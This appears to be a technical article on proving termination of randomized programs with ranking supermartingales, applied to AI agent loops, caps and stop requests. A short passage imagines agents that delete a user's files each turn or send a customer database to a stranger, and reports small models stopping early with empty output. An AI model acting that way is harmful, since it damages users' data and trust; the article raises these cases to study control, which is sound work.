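# Termination proofs for randomized programs, and whether they can certify that AI agents halt, return control and shut down

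## Randomized programs, agent loops and three ways of stopping

A probabilistic program makes some of its choices at random, with stated probabilities. Termination analysis is the branch of computer science that tries to prove, from a program's text alone, that it will halt. The usual way to prove termination for a probabilistic program is to find a ranking supermartingale, a function of the program's state that decreases on average at every step.

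AI agents may give the old subject of termination proofs a new use. An agent here is software that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in its replies until an exit test succeeds. Because the replies are randomly sampled, an agent is a sort of probabilistic program, and the mathematics should apply to it. How far it applies depends on which parts of the agent can be specified exactly and on what "stopping" means.

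### States, runs and schedulers

The state of a program consists of the line that execution has reached and the values of all the variables. A run is the sequence of states that one execution passes through. At most lines, the state determines the next one. At a random choice, the program specifies the probability of each option, such as subtracting one with probability 0.75 and adding one otherwise. At a nondeterministic choice, the program lists the options without probabilities. Nondeterministic choices represent whatever the person writing the proof does not know, such as what a user will type or what a server will send back. Modeling these as random choices would require making up the probabilities.

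Outcomes have definite probabilities only once those choices are settled by a scheduler, a rule that takes the history of the run so far, including past coin tosses, and returns one of the options. It has no access to future tosses. A termination proof must hold for every scheduler, including the worst one. *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (2017) allows schedulers to choose at random, while *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) requires them to pick a definite option each time. We assume the stricter convention here, and the difference will matter.

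Randomness also changes what it means to halt. A program that tosses a fair coin until it gets heads could get tails forever, so not every possible run ends. But the probability of getting no heads in the first k tosses is 1/2^k, which approaches zero as k grows, so the endless run has probability zero and we can reasonably ignore it.

*Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) recounts that algorithms can decide whether a program with finitely many states halts with probability 1. No algorithm can decide this for every program with infinitely many states, so people look for a separate proof for each one.

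### Three strengths of termination

T is the number of steps until the program halts, with T = ∞ if it never does. P^σ and E^σ denote probability and expected value under the scheduler σ.

- Almost-sure termination (AST): the program halts with probability 1 under every scheduler. In symbols, P^σ(T < ∞) = 1 for all σ.
- Positive almost-sure termination (PAST): the expected number of steps is finite under every scheduler. In symbols, E^σ(T) < ∞ for all σ.
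- Bounded almost-sure termination (BAST): one finite number bounds the expected running time under all schedulers. In symbols, there is a B such that E^σ(T) ≤ B for all σ.

Every BAST program is PAST, and every PAST program is AST. Researchers who study term rewriting, where a program is a set of rules for replacing one expression with another, call BAST "strong almost-sure termination", as in *On Probabilistic Term Rewriting* (2018).

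The symmetric random walk separates AST from PAST:

```
x := 1
while x > 0:
    with probability 1/2:  x := x - 1
    otherwise:             x := x + 1
```

Let q be the probability that the walk ever gets from 1 down to 0. The first step either reaches 0 or goes up to 2, and from 2 the walk must come down one level twice, which has probability q². So q = 1/2 + q²/2, which rearranges to (q − 1)² = 0. Therefore q = 1, and the program is AST. Now let m be the expected number of steps from 1 to 0. The same reasoning gives m = 1 + (1/2)(2m) = 1 + m, which no finite number satisfies. Long excursions are rare, but they are long enough to make the average infinite. Changing the step size can make the average finite. *Positive Almost-Sure Termination of Polynomial Random Walks* (Winkler and Kovács, 2025) proves that walks whose step size grows as a polynomial in the number of iterations are PAST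 once the degree of the polynomial is high enough.

For the gap between PAST and BAST one needs nondeterministic choice, since without it there is nothing for schedulers to differ about. An anonymous reviewer of *On Probabilistic Term Rewriting* found a small example, which comes to this when written as a program:

```
n := 0
while (nondeterministic choice: yes or no):
    with probability 1/2:  halt
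    n := n + 1
k := n * 2^n
while k > 0:
    k := k - 1
```

Suppose the scheduler answers "yes" ten times and then "no". The run reaches the countdown with probability 1/1,024, and the countdown takes 10,240 steps, so it adds 10 to the expected running time. The coin-tossing rounds add less than 2. If the scheduler always answers "yes", the coin still ends the run after two rounds on average. The expected running time is finite for every scheduler, but a scheduler that waits N rounds before answering "no" makes the run take at least N steps on average, and N can be arbitrarily large. Expected running time can also grow much faster than that. In an example from *From Innermost to Full Probabilistic Term Rewriting* (2024), for every k some way of settling the choices makes the expected length at least 2^(k+2).

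This gap between PAST and BAST can disappear when the setting changes slightly. If the scheduler may choose at random, it can wait N rounds with probability proportional to 1/N², which makes the expected running time of the program above infinite, so the program is not even PAST. For rewriting systems with finitely many rules, *Dependency Pairs for Expected Innermost Runtime Complexity and Strong Almost-Sure Termination* (2025) reports that the two notions are "almost always" equivalent, for instance whenever some symbol takes two or more arguments. In any case, BAST is the more useful property for someone who pays an agent's bills, because it gives a bound on the expected running time that does not depend on what the agent happens to read on the web. *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* (2016) writes ET(P) for the smallest such bound, the supremum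 of E^σ(T) over all schedulers σ.

### Inside an agent loop

Agent loops from different companies look much alike. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one inside OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic documents nearly the same cycle for agents built on its Claude models. The ordinary code around the model is called the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, a division that also suits termination proofs.

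| Step | What happens | What a proof can rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Build the prompt | The harness joins the instructions, the list of tools and the history so far | Code |
| Call the model | The harness samples a reply, one word fragment at a time | Random |
| Exit test | The harness looks for a tool call in the reply and ends the loop if there is none | Code, acting on random input |
| Call the tool | The harness runs a command, reads a file or searches the web | Code to launch it; the result is unknown |
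| Update the state | The harness appends the call and its result to the history | Code |
| Check the caps | The harness compares turns or money spent with a limit, if someone has set one | Code |

When the history gets too long for the model, the harness also replaces it with a shorter version, typically a summary. If a model writes the summary, that step is random as well.

The weak point of an agent loop is its exit test. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, describes the loop code as "purely mechanical": it runs any tools requested in the model's reply and calls the model again, until a reply requests none. The six-phase harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has the same kind of exit. The test itself is code, but it checks model output, so it is not a deterministic bound, even though the loop may well end. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang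 and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a real project whose loop continued for as long as the model's replies contained tool calls.

A proof can treat the model's replies as random or as nondeterministic. They are in fact random, since for any given prompt the software computes the probability of each next token. But nobody has a formula for the probability of a final answer as a function of the whole state, across all the prompts that might arise. A proof can assume a lower bound on that probability, but its conclusion then depends on the assumption being true. Treating each reply as a nondeterministic choice avoids the assumption, but the proof must then allow for a worst-case scheduler that always requests another tool call, so only a cap can guarantee that the loop ends.

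Many harnesses offer caps. The loop that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents as canonical has a default limit of 50 steps. It also exits when a checking program confirms that the goal has been met, when it detects no progress over three steps, or when the budget runs out. Even with a cap, the guarantee needs to be stated exactly. Anthropic notes that its harness checks spending against the limit only after each reply arrives, so the total can exceed the limit by the cost of that reply, plus whatever any subagents still running spend before they stop.

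### The subtask loop

A toy agent starts with n = 10 open subtasks. On each pass it closes one with probability p or adds one with probability 1 − p, and it halts when n = 0. With p = 0.75, the agent is a random walk biased toward 0, the same program that *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* uses as an example.

Proofs about such a loop need two notions from probability theory. The conditional expectation of a quantity is its average given what has happened so far. If N_t subtasks are open after t passes and the loop has not halted, then the expected number after the next pass, given the history, is

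p(N_t − 1) + (1 − p)(N_t + 1) = N_t + 1 − 2p.

With ten subtasks open and p = 0.75, the conditional expectation is 9.5. It depends on N_t, so before the run it is random. Averaging it over all possible histories gives the ordinary expected value. This is why one can prove something about whole runs by checking a single step from each state.

A stopping time is a random time whose arrival can be determined, at each step, from the history up to that step. The first pass that leaves no open subtasks is a stopping time. The last pass on which ten subtasks are open is not, because recognising it would require knowing that the count will never return to ten. Termination proofs add up expected changes until the program halts, and the rule for when to stop adding must not depend on the future.

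The loop's drift, or expected change per pass, is 1 − 2p. Giesl, Giesl and Hark (2019), in *Computing Expected Runtimes for Constant Probability Programs*, proved that the sign of the drift determines whether and how such random walks terminate, so the subtask loop's termination depends on whether p is above, at or below one half.

A real agent has no fixed p. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) lists assumptions that could be used instead. Each state has a whole-number rank, with rank 0 for the goal. After every possible history, the agent has probability at least ε of choosing an action that is certain to lower the rank, and no other action ever raises it. An agent starting at rank r then needs at most r decreases, each taking at most 1/ε steps on average, so the expected number of steps to the goal is at most r/ε. For r = 10 and ε = 0.2, this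 bound is 50 steps. The subtask loop already breaks the second condition, because it can add subtasks. The first condition requires a guarantee about a language model's behavior after every history it might face, so the paper offers no general bound for agents of this type.

### Halting, returning control and answering a stop request

People who ask whether an agent "stops" may have any of three properties in mind:

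- the loop halts;
- control returns to a person again and again;
- a halt always follows a stop request.

In ordinary products, halting and returning control do not always happen together. In the coding agent that Bolin describes, each turn ends with a message and control goes back to the user, who may then start another turn. A session could therefore go on for ever and still return control infinitely often. A cap on turns does not necessarily bound the session either, because in Anthropic's harness a message that is waiting when the cap takes effect starts a new turn and resets the count. In the autopilot mode that GitHub documents, if the loop ends before the model has marked the task as complete, the harness inserts a message telling the model to continue, and the loop restarts. The inner loop has then halted without returning control to the user, so a correct proof that it halts would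 not show that the user gets control back.

Stop requests come from outside the loop. The Strands Agents framework's documentation, *Agent Loop*, lists "cancelled" as one reason a loop can end, along with the model finishing its reply. An agent that watches a server indefinitely need not halt by itself, but it can still satisfy the stop-request property. A loop that always halts satisfies the property trivially, since it halts after any request, but the halt might come three days later. A useful version of the property therefore needs a deadline. It also has to treat the moment of the request as a nondeterministic choice, because a person may press the button halfway through a tool call.

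None of the three properties implies good behaviour. An agent that halts immediately without doing anything satisfies the first. Something similar happens in practice. In *Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (2026), small language models tended to stop early with empty output, especially when the history was long, and the harness had to prompt them again. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that its loop halts within a fixed number of rounds for any sequence of drafts, including adversarial ones. The proof only counts rounds, so it holds even if every draft is nonsense.

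An agent could return control promptly on every turn and still delete one of the user's files each time. An agent that halts as soon as someone tells it to may already have sent a customer database to a stranger.

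## Ranking supermartingales and why they prove termination, 1953 to 2015

The classic way to prove that an ordinary program terminates is to find a ranking function, a method Robert Floyd introduced in 1967. A ranking function assigns each state a non-negative whole number that decreases with every step. Since the number can't fall below zero, the program must halt, and the starting number is an upper bound on how many steps it takes.

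This method fails when a loop's progress depends on a coin toss. *Probabilistic Termination* (Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns, 2015) gives the example of a loop that tosses a coin and lowers n by 1 only on heads. After tails the state is the same as before, so no function of the state can have fallen. A ranking supermartingale only has to fall on average, and n does, by half a unit per toss.

### From queues to programs

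The idea of following one number instead of a whole system comes from stability theory, which control engineers still use. In 1892 Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove that a system settles down by finding an energy-like function that decreases along every path, without solving the system's equations of motion. For example, a pendulum with friction loses energy until it hangs still, whatever path it takes.

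The counterpart for Markov chains, random processes whose next state depends only on the present one, is Foster's criterion. Foster (1953), in *On the Stochastic Matrices Associated with Certain Queuing Processes*, applied general theorems about such chains to queues that the statistician David Kendall had been studying. In modern terms, the criterion asks for a non-negative function of the state that falls on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step from any state outside a finite set. If the function's expected next value is also finite inside that set, the chain returns to the set in finite expected time. For a queue, the function can be the number of people waiting. If customers arrive more slowly than the clerk serves them, that number falls on average whenever anyone is waiting, so the queue empties again in finite expected time, and the same is true of the subtask loop, which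 is a queue of this kind.

Early work on programs dealt with those that have finitely many states. McIver, Morgan and colleagues (2018), in *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination*, credit Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983) with a method that is complete for such programs, meaning that it can prove termination for every one that halts with probability 1. They also restate a rule from a 2005 book by McIver and Morgan, which uses a whole-number function that stays between two fixed limits. On every pass, the function falls with probability at least some fixed ε > 0, though it may otherwise rise. If the limits are H apart, the function always has a chance of at least ε^H of falling H times in a row, which would end the loop. This chance recurs for as long as the loop runs, so the loop finishes with probability 1.

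This argument proves termination but gives poor estimates of running time. Suppose the subtask loop closes a subtask with probability 0.6 and its list holds at most 20 subtasks. The chance of 20 closures in a row is about 1 in 27,000, so the argument bounds the expected running time by about 547,000 passes. The true expected running time, starting from ten subtasks, is at most 50 passes. The bound is so loose because the argument relies only on unbroken runs of closures and leaves out the steady progress the loop makes between them.

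Bournez and Garnier (2005) extended the average-decrease condition to programs with nondeterministic choices. They worked with term rewriting, where several rules may apply to the same expression and a scheduler picks one, and they required the function to fall by ε on average whichever rule it picks. They also introduced positive almost-sure termination (PAST) and stated that their method was complete for it. According to Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns, nobody disputed the completeness claim for a decade.

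Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013), in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, extended the method to real-valued variables sampled from continuous distributions, such as the normal distribution. They used supermartingales, random quantities whose expected next value, given the past, is no larger than the present value. They also wrote software that searches for suitable functions automatically. The programs they analyzed had no nondeterministic choices.

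Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns put those choices back and proved a bound on the expected running time. They also proposed a rule for proving that nested loops terminate, one loop at a time. *Modular Verification for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2019) showed that this rule is unsound because it can "prove" termination for a program that has a nonzero chance of running forever.

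### The definition and the proof

Let P(s, a, s′) be the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the scheduler picks option a. If s offers no nondeterministic choice, there is only one option. A ranking supermartingale is a function V from states to real numbers, together with a fixed ε > 0, such that

- V(s) ≥ 0 for every reachable state s, including the states in which the program has halted;
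- Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ≤ V(s) − ε for every reachable state s in which the program is still running and every option a, where the sum runs over all s′.

With continuous random choices, the sum becomes an integral.

**Theorem.** If such a V exists, then E^σ(T) ≤ V(start)/ε for every scheduler σ.

To prove it, fix a scheduler. Let V_t be the value of V after t steps, held constant once the program has halted. Let 1[T > t] equal 1 if the program is still running after t steps and 0 otherwise.

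1. The second condition holds for whichever option the scheduler picks, so E[V_{t+1} | history] ≤ V_t − ε · 1[T > t].
2. Averaging over all histories gives E[V_{t+1}] ≤ E[V_t] − ε · P(T > t), since the average of 1[T > t] is the probability that T > t.
3. Adding up these inequalities for t = 0, 1, …, N − 1 gives E[V_N] ≤ V(start) − ε · (P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > N − 1)).
4. V is never negative, so E[V_N] ≥ 0. Therefore P(T > 0) + … + P(T > N − 1) ≤ V(start)/ε for every N.
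5. As N grows, the sum approaches E(T), because a run of length 3 contributes to the terms for t = 0, 1 and 2, and in general a run of length k contributes to exactly k terms. Therefore E(T) ≤ V(start)/ε.

The program therefore halts with probability 1, since any chance of running forever would make the expected time infinite. The bound is also the same for every scheduler, so the method proves bounded almost-sure termination (BAST), the strongest of the three kinds of termination.

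Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns used essentially this argument, with the program halting when V reaches 0. Kenyon-Roberts and Ong (2021), in *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus*, replace that moment with any stopping time, as in the version above, so V may still be positive when the program halts. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan had instead shown that V_t + εt is a supermartingale for as long as the program runs. It is also bounded below, so by a standard theorem it converges to a finite value with probability 1. If the program ran forever, V_t would then have to fall towards minus infinity, which is impossible because V_t is bounded below. This proves that the program halts but gives no figure for how long it takes.

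### The subtask loop at p = 0.6

If p = 0.6 in the subtask loop, then V = n is never negative and has drift 1 − 2p = −0.2, so the theorem applies with ε = 0.2. Starting from ten open subtasks, the loop's expected running time is at most 10/0.2 = 50 passes.

In this case the bound is exact. Chatterjee and Fu (2017), in *Termination of Nondeterministic Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, proved a matching lower bound. The expected running time is at least V(start)/δ if V never falls by more than δ on average and the average size of its steps is bounded. Here δ is also 0.2. They show that the condition on step size is necessary with an example in which V starts at 3 and falls by exactly 1 on average, but the expected running time is only 2 steps because the jumps keep doubling in size.

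The proof still holds if p varies with the state or a scheduler picks a new p on every pass, as long as p never drops below 0.6. Under that condition, V = n falls by at least 0.2 in expectation on each pass.

If an unsuccessful pass adds two subtasks instead of one, the expected change in V at p = 0.6 is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = +0.2, so the list grows on average. The agent would then need p above 2/3 for the list to shrink on average.

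### Why V must be bounded below

Line 4 of the proof is the only one that uses V ≥ 0. The following program shows what can happen without it:

```
x := 1
k := 1
while x > 0:
    with probability 1/2^k:  x := x - 2^(k+1)
    otherwise:               x := x + 1
    k := k + 1
```

In round k, the average change in x is −2^(k+1)/2^k + (1 − 1/2^k) = −1 − 1/2^k, so x falls by more than 1 on average in every round. If V = x were allowed, the theorem would imply an expected running time of at most one round. But the program halts only if x makes one of the big drops, and the chance that this never happens is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. The average falls because a few runs end at very large negative values, while x rises in every run that continues. Chatterjee and Fu give a similar example that runs forever with probability e^(−π²/6), about 19%.

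While this program is running, x is positive. The problem is the value when it halts, which is why the definition includes halted states.

Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan let V go below zero, as long as it never falls below −K for some constant K. Adding K to V makes it non-negative, so the bound becomes (V(start) + K)/ε. In one of their examples, a tortoise starts at t = 30 and advances by 1 on every pass. A hare starts at h = 0 and, with probability 1/2, jumps a random distance between 0 and 10. The loop ends when the hare is ahead. V is the gap t − h, which shrinks by 1.5 per pass on average because the hare moves 2.5 and the tortoise moves 1. The hare's last jump can carry it up to 9 ahead, so K = 9 and the expected number of passes is at most 39/1.5 = 26. Leaving out K would give 30/1.5 = 20, which is too low because the hare always finishes ahead of the tortoise.

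### The converse

Every BAST program with countably many states, such as one whose variables hold whole numbers, has a ranking supermartingale. The program's worst-case expected running time is itself a ranking supermartingale.

Let W(s) be the supremum, over all schedulers, of the expected number of steps remaining from state s. W is never negative, and W = 0 once the program has halted. We still have to show that W falls by at least 1 on average at every step.

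Take a running state s and any option a. If s′ is a possible next state, W(s′) must be finite, because otherwise W(s) would be infinite too. By the definition of a supremum, for any small η > 0 there is a scheduler that makes the program run for at least W(s′) − η further steps on average from s′. Now build a new scheduler that picks a at s, waits to see which s′ comes up, and then follows the scheduler chosen for that s′. Its expected running time from s is at least

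1 + Σ P(s, a, s′) · (W(s′) − η) = 1 + Σ P(s, a, s′) · W(s′) − η.

No scheduler can exceed W(s), so W(s) is at least this large. This holds for every η > 0, so Σ P(s, a, s′) · W(s′) ≤ W(s) − 1, which makes W a ranking supermartingale with ε = 1. In the subtask loop at p = 0.6, W(n) = 5n, which is V = n multiplied by 5.

Together with the theorem, this shows that a program with countably many states has a ranking supermartingale if and only if it is BAST. *On Probabilistic Term Rewriting* proves this for rewriting systems, and Chatterjee and Fu prove it for programs with integer variables, nondeterministic choices and recursive procedures. Letting schedulers toss coins makes no difference, because a random mixture of schedulers cannot have a higher expected running time than the supremum over the schedulers it mixes. The method is also complete for PAST when programs have no nondeterministic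 choices, because BAST and PAST then coincide. The countdown program from the previous section shows that this fails for programs with nondeterministic choices. Its expected running time is finite for each scheduler but has no common bound, so it cannot have a ranking supermartingale. The symmetric random walk cannot have one either, because its expected running time is infinite. Proving that it terminates requires the weaker rules that researchers developed later.

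Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns were right that Bournez and Garnier's claim fails for PAST, but they also stated that even some BAST programs have no ranking supermartingale. Their example is a quiz game. After m correct answers, the contestant chooses nondeterministically whether to stop and take 2^m dollars or guess the answer to another question, with a 50% chance of being right. A wrong answer ends the game with m dollars. Once the game ends, the contestant spends the winnings at one dollar per step, and the program halts when the money is gone.

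After m correct answers, the highest expected winnings are 2^m + m + 1, and their average after one more question is the same. Because this average does not fall, Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns concluded that no ranking supermartingale exists.

But answering a question also takes a step, and they had counted only the spending. Let V be 2^m + m + 3 while the contestant is deciding, and the remaining money afterwards. If the contestant stops, V drops to 2^m. If the contestant guesses, the average next value is

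½(2^(m+1) + m + 4) + ½m = 2^m + m + 2,

a fall of exactly 1. The game therefore takes at most V(start) = 4 steps on average, counting each decision and each dollar spent as one step. Chatterjee and Fu, who count every line of the program, give a function that starts at 19. *On Probabilistic Term Rewriting* also identifies the uncounted steps as the error, and thanks Ferrer Fioriti for the analysis.

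Chatterjee and Fu point out that definitions also played a part. Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns run all schedulers on the same coin tosses and take the longest running time among them. In effect, this allows a quiz contestant to foresee the tosses and stop just before the first wrong answer. This contestant wins 2^k dollars with probability 1/2^(k+1), for every k, so the expected winnings are infinite. Ferrer Fioriti and Hermanns's completeness theorem covers only programs whose expected running time is finite even when the scheduler can foresee the tosses, so it excludes the quiz game. Ordinary schedulers cannot see future tosses, so this requirement is stricter than it needs to be.

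The converse does not help anyone find a proof, because writing down W requires knowing the program's expected running time, which is usually harder to find than some cruder V. It is also not obvious that W has a formula. *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) addressed this for programs without nondeterministic choices. It introduced a formal language such that, if the language can express a function of the final state, it can also express that function's expected value in terms of the initial state. For a program that halts with probability 1, the expected running time is the expected final value of an added variable that counts steps, so the language can express that too. Proving anything about the resulting formula may still be very hard.

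### How likely is a very long run?

Even if the expected running time is 50 passes, some runs may take much longer. Someone who caps the toy agent at 200 passes will want to know how likely the cap is to cut a run short. Several methods can bound that probability, and they require different information.

Markov's inequality bounds the probability of a long run using only the expected running time. If more than a quarter of runs lasted 200 or more passes, those runs alone would push the average above 50. So the probability of running past 200 passes is at most 50/200 = 25%.

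Chebyshev's inequality also uses the variance, which one can calculate here because p is known exactly. To get from ten subtasks to none, the loop must come down one level ten times, and these ten descents are independent. Let D be the number of passes in one descent. With probability 0.6, D is 1. Otherwise the count goes up, and the loop needs two more descents after that pass. The mean m therefore satisfies m = 1 + 0.8m, so m = 5. Similarly, E(D²) = 29 + 0.8 · E(D²), so E(D²) = 145 and the variance of D is 145 − 25 = 120. Ten descents have a mean of 50 passes and a variance of 1,200. A run of more than 200 passes is more than 150 above the mean, and Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of that by 1,200/150², or about 5%.

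Hoeffding's inequality uses the fact that no single pass changes the count by more than 1. If the random walk continued below zero instead of halting, its expected count after 200 passes would be 10 − 200 × 0.2 = −30. If the loop has not halted by then, the count is still positive, so it is at least 30 above its expected value. For N independent steps, each confined to a range of width w, the chance that their sum exceeds its expected value by d or more is at most exp(−2d²/(Nw²)). With N = 200, w = 2 and d = 30, this bound is exp(−2.25), or about 10%.

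The steps of a real agent would hardly be independent, since each reply depends on the history. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced into this kind of program analysis, covers that case. Chatterjee and Fu state the version for running times. If V never changes by more than c in one step, then for every N > V(start)/ε,

P(T > N) ≤ exp(−(εN − V(start))² / (2N(c + ε)²)).

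With c = 1 and ε = 0.2, this gives a bound of 21% at 200 passes. The bound is weaker than the 10% above because its proof allows for changes of up to 1.2 in either direction, a range of 2.4 instead of 2.

All of these bounds overestimate the probability that this walk runs past 200 passes, which is actually about 0.5%. At higher caps, the order of the bounds changes.

| Cap | Markov | Chebyshev | Hoeffding | Chatterjee and Fu |
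|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 passes | 25% | 5.3% | 10.5% | 21% |
| 400 passes | 12.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 passes | 5% | 0.13% | 1 in 70 million | 1 in 280,000 |

Doubling the cap halves Markov's bound and, once the cap is far above the mean, divides Chebyshev's by about four. The other two bounds shrink exponentially, but only because the steps are bounded. Chatterjee and Fu show that without a limit on step size, Markov's inequality gives the best possible bound in general. Even a known limit helps little if it is large. If one bad pass could open 1,000 subtasks, c would be 1,000, and their bound at 1,000 passes would be almost 100%, even if V still fell by 0.2 on average.

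## Automatic search for certificates of a fixed shape, 2013 to 2023

Checking a ranking supermartingale is routine, but someone has to find one first. A computer can search for one if a person fixes the shape of the function in advance. The person chooses a template, which is a formula with unknown coefficients such as V = a·n + b, and a solver looks for values of a and b that make V a ranking supermartingale. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan's 2013 software worked this way, and so did many later tools.

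### From "for all states" to a linear program

Take the subtask loop with p = 0.6, and require V = a·n + b to fall by at least 1 per pass on average. Asking for 1 loses nothing, because dividing V by ε turns a fall of ε into a fall of 1. The coefficients must satisfy two conditions:

- a·n + b ≥ 0 for every n ≥ 0;
- 0.6·(a(n − 1) + b) + 0.4·(a(n + 1) + b) ≤ a·n + b − 1 for every n ≥ 1.

In the second condition, n cancels, leaving a ≥ 5. The first must hold for infinitely many values of n, so no solver can try them all. Farkas' lemma makes this unnecessary. Suppose that at least one point x satisfies a system of linear inequalities Mx ≤ r. Then the system implies uᵀx ≤ s if and only if there are multipliers y ≥ 0 with Mᵀy = u and rᵀy ≤ s. In other words, if a linear inequality follows from the system, one can derive it by multiplying the system's inequalities by non-negative numbers, adding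 them up, and raising the right-hand side if necessary. For example, k ≥ 0 and n − k ≥ 0 together imply 3n − 2k ≥ 0, because 3n − 2k = 3(n − k) + k.

Here the known inequality is −n ≤ 0, and it has to imply −a·n ≤ b. The lemma requires a y ≥ 0 with −y = −a and 0 ≤ b, so a and b must both be non-negative. The constraints reduce to a ≥ 5 and b ≥ 0. A linear-programming solver, which minimizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, can then find the smallest V(10) = 10a + b. It returns a = 5 and b = 0, so V = 5n and the bound is again 50 passes.

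This works because M and r contain only known numbers from the program. The unknown coefficients appear in u and s, so the solver never has to multiply one unknown by another.

The search also needs an invariant, a fact that holds whenever execution reaches a given line. In the subtask loop, the invariant is n ≥ 0. Without it, V would have to be non-negative for every n, and the only linear functions that meet this condition are constants, which never decrease. Tools usually run a separate program first to find invariants.

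### Who makes the choices?

Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues worked out how hard this search is when all of a program's arithmetic is linear (*Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs*, 2015). They give V separate coefficients for each line of the program, since each line counts as a step. When the program has no nondeterministic choices, or a worst-case scheduler makes them, their algorithm decides in polynomial time whether a linear V exists for the given invariant, and finds one if it does. The 2013 method could run into quadratic constraints even without nondeterminism, because it required V to be negative at the exit. Chatterjee and colleagues replaced "less than 0" with "at most K" for some negative K, which keeps the constraints linear.

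Allowing worst-case choices adds little computation. V must fall whichever option the scheduler takes, so each option only adds more linear constraints. If the scheduler may pick any p from 0.6 to 1 on each pass, the average change in V is a(1 − 2p), which is linear in p, so the solver needs to check only the two ends. p = 0.6 gives a ≥ 5 and p = 1 gives a ≥ 1, so the answer is again V = 5n. The method suits agent loops because it handles such choices and because a harness's turn counters and budgets also change by addition and subtraction.

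The search becomes much harder if the program contains "angelic" choices, which are made by someone who wants it to halt, such as a programmer who has left a few settings blank. V then has to fall for only one of the options, and which one may depend on the state. Expressing this condition requires products of unknown multipliers and unknown coefficients. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for programs with no randomness, and that an algorithm can solve it using a polynomial amount of memory. To prove hardness, they turn a logical formula into a loop that sets each variable to 0 or 1 by an angelic choice and halts once the formula is true. Finding a certificate for the loop then amounts to deciding whether the formula can be true.

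Even in the easy case, the search yields only an upper bound on the expected running time. Approximating the true value can be very hard (PSPACE-hard), even for programs with no random or nondeterministic choices, and the value may be irrational. Chatterjee and colleagues use a loop that starts at n = 1, adds 1 or subtracts 2 with equal probability, and halts when n drops below 1. The loop takes 1 + √5 passes on average, about 3.24. Because n can end at −1, the best linear certificate is V = 2n + 2, which gives a bound of 4.

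In their experiments, the bounds were close to the true values. For a walk that starts at 10 and moves down with probability 0.7 and up with probability 0.3, the solver took at most 0.02 seconds and gave a bound of 83.5 on the average number of program steps. The true average is a little over 75, since the walk takes 25 passes on average and each pass has three steps.

A failed search proves very little, because the program may run forever, the invariant may be too weak, or the program may halt for a reason that no linear function captures.

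### A loop that needs a quadratic

Suppose the agent rereads its notes on every open subtask before it works on one, and each attempt to read a note succeeds half the time:

```
while n > 0:
    k := n
    while k > 0:
        with probability 1/2:  k := k - 1
    with probability 0.6:  n := n - 1
    otherwise:             n := n + 1
```

If each reading attempt and each change to n counts as one step, the program takes 5n² + 30n steps on average from n subtasks, or 800 steps from ten. It has no linear ranking supermartingale, since that would bound the expected running time by a linear function of n. But it has a quadratic one, V = 5n² + 28n + 2k. Each reading attempt lowers 2k, and so V, by 1 on average. When the agent finishes reading, k is 0 and V is 5n² + 28n. Changing n and resetting k then lowers V by 1 on average.

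*Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs through Positivstellensatz's* automates the search for polynomial certificates, including quadratic ones for simple linear programs that have no linear certificate. The German word in the title refers to a family of theorems that do for polynomials what Farkas' lemma does for linear functions. To show that a polynomial f is non-negative wherever g₁ ≥ 0, …, g_m ≥ 0, one looks for an expression

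f = σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σ_m g_m,

in which each σ is a sum of squares of polynomials and so can't be negative. Some versions also use products of the g's. The function V above is already in this form. Its invariants are n ≥ 0 and k ≥ 0, with σ₀ = 5n², σ₁ = 28 and σ₂ = 2.

A computer can find such expressions with semidefinite programming, an extension of linear programming in which some of the unknowns form a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀQm for some such matrix Q, where m is a vector of powers and products of the variables. The coefficients of V still appear linearly, so the solver can search for V and the σ's together.

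The 2016 paper describes its method as sound and "semi-complete" over a large class of programs, meaning that if a suitable certificate exists, raising the allowed degree eventually finds it. But the amount of computation rises quickly with the degree. A polynomial in ten variables has 66 coefficients at degree 2 and 1,001 at degree 4. The solvers also usually work with rounded decimals, so a careful user rechecks the result in exact arithmetic. If a program's expected running time grows exponentially with its input, no polynomial of any degree can serve as a certificate.

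### Several functions in order of priority

Programmers who prove that ordinary nested loops terminate usually use several simple functions instead of one complicated one. They compare these functions in order, as a dictionary sorts words by the first letter and then by the next. Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný extended this method to randomized programs in *Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales*. Their certificate is a list of non-negative functions (V₁, …, V_m). At each step, one function must fall by at least ε on average and the ones before it must not rise on average, while the ones after it may change by any amount.

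For the note-reading program, the list is (5n, 2k). A reading attempt leaves 5n unchanged and lowers 2k by 1 on average. A change to n lowers 5n by 1 on average. k then jumps from 0 to the new n, which is allowed because k has lower priority.

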